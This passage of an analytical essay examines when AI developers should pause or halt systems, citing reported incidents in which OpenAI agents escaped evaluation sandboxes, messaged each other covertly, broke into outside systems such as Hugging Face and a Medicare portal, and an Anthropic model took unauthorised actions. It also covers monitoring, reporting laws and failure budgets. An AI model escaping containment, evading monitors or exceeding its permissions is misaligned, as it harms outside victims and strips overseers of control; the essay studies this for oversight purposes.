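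A smaller halt earlier in the year involved an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. In a post of 20 July, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by the model that the company's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. This is close to the textbook use of a pause, because it gave OpenAI time to build a test it could apply before restarting.

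The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show what happens when the condition for restarting is too weak. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages, both of which were forbidden. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed one known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations. The people in charge didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI had checked that the service worked, but that was little evidence that the agents would stay within their limits. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluations, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

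Outsiders had trouble establishing why OpenAI paused again in September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys at the Department of Education. In another, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents obtained no private information in either case. A month later, OpenAI gave a different reason. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, a research model had exploited a configuration error in September and briefly reached the internet. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began around 20 September, several days before the public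 heard of it.

This time OpenAI tested the repairs more seriously. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, then fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI barred internet access while training its most advanced models. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a more useful condition for resuming training than a rebuilt service, but it does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

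The number of test attempts also matters. If 100 test agents try to escape after the repairs and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is still about 3%, which would allow about 300 escapes over 10,000 similar training tasks. OpenAI could make its next restart much easier to judge by publishing how many escape attempts its test agents made after the last repair and how many succeeded. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

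OpenAI also held back a finished model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar was extremely high. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell without a number. If the bar were at most one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks, an auditor could check that the model met it by running about 30,000 tasks and finding no unauthorised actions.

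### Anthropic's pause, and a disagreement about whether one was needed

Anthropic's case is harder to reconstruct. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, but they can justify a pause for the same reason that a single report can early in a deployment.

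In mid-August, though, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with its own pause if it paused because some of those safeguards were not yet in place. Whether a company should pause depends on which safeguards it has in place. It can believe that its models are safe enough with good monitoring and still have to stop the runs that lack it.

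Both companies had reason to pause before they knew any failure rate. The work could wait, the people the agents might harm had never agreed to take part, and investigators could expect to learn a good deal within weeks. But OpenAI says its pause required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Some of the stopped research was on safety, and OpenAI tried to move that research to the new systems first.

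### The 30-minute rule

The closest thing to an explicit halting rule in OpenAI's posts applies to single alerts. Automated monitors now run whenever the most capable models train or take tests with tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

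This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If a team dismisses an alert only when it is 95% sure the alert is false, it will pause whenever a real violation is more than 5% likely. By the treatment formula, that threshold is right if leaving a real violation running is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. A few hours of idle computers seem minor enough, compared with a break-in at another company, to justify that ratio, and one could argue for a higher one.

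The rule works only where monitors are running. In July they weren't running on these evaluations, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result probably overstates how well it would catch the next one.

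Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In return, the company learns within minutes of failures that might otherwise have gone unreported. A developer that doesn't monitor its models saves money but may miss such failures.

### What a search does to the count

After the July break-in, OpenAI began reviewing what its models had been doing. It published six reports of concerning behaviour in September and then disclosed the incidents on government websites. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Because these disclosures followed the review, plotting them by date would make misbehaviour appear to rise sharply through the autumn.

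The plot would mostly reflect stimulated reporting, because OpenAI itself was searching more thoroughly for incidents. The company had made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in July and applied them to old records. Much of what it found had happened months before anyone disclosed it. The figure of 100 organisations isn't a count of failures either, since one agent may have troubled several organisations, or several agents the same one. OpenAI also didn't say how many tasks its agents had carried out, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

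But a search can also show what fraction of failures people had been reporting. Suppose staff at the payment company had reported 6.5 failures per million invoices, and a search of the accounts raises the known failures to 45 per million, when the true number is 50. Staff had then reported 6.5 of the 45 known failures, or 14%, which is slightly above the true 13% because the search also missed some failures. OpenAI could publish the equivalent figure, the share of the episodes in its review that somebody had already flagged at the time. That figure would be more useful than the total for interpreting future incident reports.

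Some of OpenAI's evidence does point to a real increase. OpenAI used the same kind of monitoring across a whole training run and found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them both became more common as the run went on. Because the rise appeared within a single review, people looking harder can't easily explain it. These are proper rates, and a developer could set a limit on them in advance if it measured them during the run rather than two months later.

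Such a limit would apply only to the setting where the developer measured the rate. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during these hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The rate also depended on the tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their forbidden message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A test with more impossible tasks would produce a higher failure rate from the same model. The July incident was therefore good evidence for halting these evaluations but weak evidence about whether to halt ChatGPT.

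### How long outsiders wait to hear

An outside agency can't act on a failure it doesn't know about. After an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June, 84 days passed before agency staff saw the company's email. At least 29 of those days came after OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face faster. It made the connection on 20 July, notified the victim and went public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, so there was little left to keep quiet, whereas nobody in Australia knew there was anything to ask about. That may explain the difference, though OpenAI may simply have taken the second case more seriously.

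According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU's code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A five-day limit on telling the victim would have required the Medicare email by 17 August instead of 10 September. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI's team documented the break-in. The clock starts only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

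The European reports also go to authorities rather than the public. Some episodes fit none of the categories. For example, when OpenAI's agents took over the dormant German wiki, they caused no obvious security breach or measurable harm, but a regulator checking whether the agents stay within their instructions would want to know about it.

A developer that wants to be open can't always publish what it finds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that disclosure depends partly on other firms. If an agent discovers a weakness in another company's software, that company decides whether to reveal it. This is a sensible way to protect the software's users, but it makes the public count of incidents depend on whether the affected companies agree to be named.

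### What the law treats as an incident

Existing laws set out when a developer must report an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them as they stood in April 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers the developers of the most advanced models. The triggers it describes are all types of event rather than failure rates, and none sets the number of incidents that should stop a system.

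Under the AI Act, an event generally counts as a *serious incident* only if harm has already occurred. One category covers serious harm to a person's health, but developers have no measurable standard for "serious". Another covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach it and work out how the breach would appear in the developer's data.

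SB 53 requires reports of *critical safety incidents* and sets precise, very high thresholds: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues find that one trigger, a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, doesn't require confirmed harm.

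The payment agent would never come near the Californian damage threshold. At $50,000 per failure, reaching $1 billion would take 20,000 failures in a single incident, because the law has no provision for adding incidents together. An agent could fail at many times its break-even rate for years without triggering a report.

A duty to report incidents also achieves little when nobody is monitoring for them. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July evaluations, so the company had nothing to report for more than a week after the break-in began. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that the company has asked California to update SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. A duty to monitor probably matters more than a duty to report, because monitoring raises the share of failures that anybody knows about.

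The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, handles some of this better. Its thresholds are lower, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. Firms must also add together incidents that share a cause, so three misdirected payments from the same faulty update would reach the €100,000 threshold even though two wouldn't.

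### A proposed list of international triggers

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within the scope of the rules? Military uses, for example, may be excluded.
3. Did the system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm.
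4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is a decision to escalate, send an alert or take no international action. None of these halts the system, although escalating could lead to a halt.

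The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three to no action. The fourth criterion strongly influenced these outcomes. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might have scored only 2 or 3 for severity on its own, but assessing them together led to an escalation.

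That result is puzzling, however, because escalating on severity requires a score of at least 4. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached 4 in any category of harm when scored with the scale's quantified descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no way of adding categories together. The assessors seem to have escalated these two cases because they were plainly serious. If so, the decision was reasonable, but the criteria did not really determine it. The test also involved only ten incidents, and the people who wrote the criteria applied them, so other assessors might reach different results.

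### A budget for failures

*Evaluation Blindness* proposes giving each use of AI a *failure budget*, the maximum number of failures allowed per 1,000 requests. The budget is 1 for decisions such as approving credit or sorting patients by urgency, 5 for customer-service chatbots, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as a half.

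In the paper's example, a credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which uses 5% of the budget. The paper mistakenly reports 50% and gives the system a warning. By the paper's own formula the system is healthy, and even 50% would only count as "elevated", which is milder than a warning. A company that used the wrong figure in a halting rule would stop its credit system for no reason.

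A deeper problem with using the budgets to decide on a halt is that they are based on broad classes of risk, not on the costs of failure and of the fallback. If the payment agent had the strictest budget and each misdirected payment counted as critical, it would exceed its budget only at 333 failures per million invoices, 11 times its break-even rate.

The budget also counts only observed failures, which is odd because the paper's main finding is that more than half of the public incidents it studied were silent. If staff reported 13% of the agent's failures, the agent would have to fail about 2,600 times per million to exceed the budget, and even then the formula would not require a halt.

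A budget is still useful because it makes a company agree on a limit before it deploys a system, but the company has to choose the number differently. For the payment agent, the right budget is the number of reports expected at break-even, which is about 13 per million invoices at the middle of the reporting range.

### One severe event, or a rate?

The best argument for acting on one event is that some events almost never happen when a system is working properly. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox because the disease no longer occurs naturally, so one case can't be part of the usual background. Intussusception after the RotaShield vaccine was harder to interpret because some infants develop it without the vaccine.

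An agent's escape from a test environment is more like a case of smallpox. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its environment can't contain a new model. The chance of an escape in a given month is 50% if the environment can't contain the model and 0.1% if it can. One escape would raise the developer's estimate from 5% to 96%. A misdirected payment is only four times as likely from the bad payment agent as from the sound one, so one report would raise a 5% suspicion that the agent is bad to 17%. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on their exact values.

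Agents that run on the same model also don't fail independently. In July, agents passed on what they had discovered to others, so the first escape made the next ones more likely. Waiting for a clear incident rate would have delayed a halt while the problem spread. Gomez and colleagues add that the developer may see a dangerous event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but never see the harm that follows elsewhere. In that case, waiting may not produce any more reports.

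Halting a system after a single severe event makes less sense as use grows. Suppose an acceptably safe system causes a certain kind of severe event once in a billion tasks and handles ten billion tasks a year. A rule requiring a halt after every such event would stop it about every five weeks. At that level of use, such an event should lead to an investigation, or at most a pause, unless it shows that something has changed.

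The more serious objection is that California's 50-person threshold misses harm that is frequent but moderate in each incident. A system that seriously injured 40 people in one incident every week would injure more than 2,000 a year without crossing the threshold, while one that injured 51 people once would cross it. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch the first system but miss one that injured 25 people twice a week. Any trigger based on the size of single incidents has this gap, and only adding up injuries across incidents will close it.

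For harms that have no clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and acting when the rate rises abnormally above its baseline. One of their examples uses OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An event-based rule works poorly here because it would be triggered constantly if these cases counted as incidents and never if they didn't.

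Watching for a change avoids that, but a trend can't show whether the usual level is acceptable. Some of the 500,000 people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the number doesn't show how much harm the chatbot causes or whether they would be better off without it. Finding out would require comparing them with similar people who use something else or nothing, much as vaccine researchers compare the rate of illness after a dose with the usual rate.

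A developer could use both kinds of trigger. Any event on a short list of severe events would lead to an immediate pause, and the system's rate of harm, compared with the fallback's, would determine whether to withdraw it. The first trigger is already feasible, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a version of it. The second needs agreed categories of harm, continuous measurement and enough data to establish a rate. Currently, OpenAI reports signs of mental illness among its users, while Anthropic reports conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives. These categories overlap, but nobody can add the figures together or use one to check the other, and each company in effect sets its own baseline.
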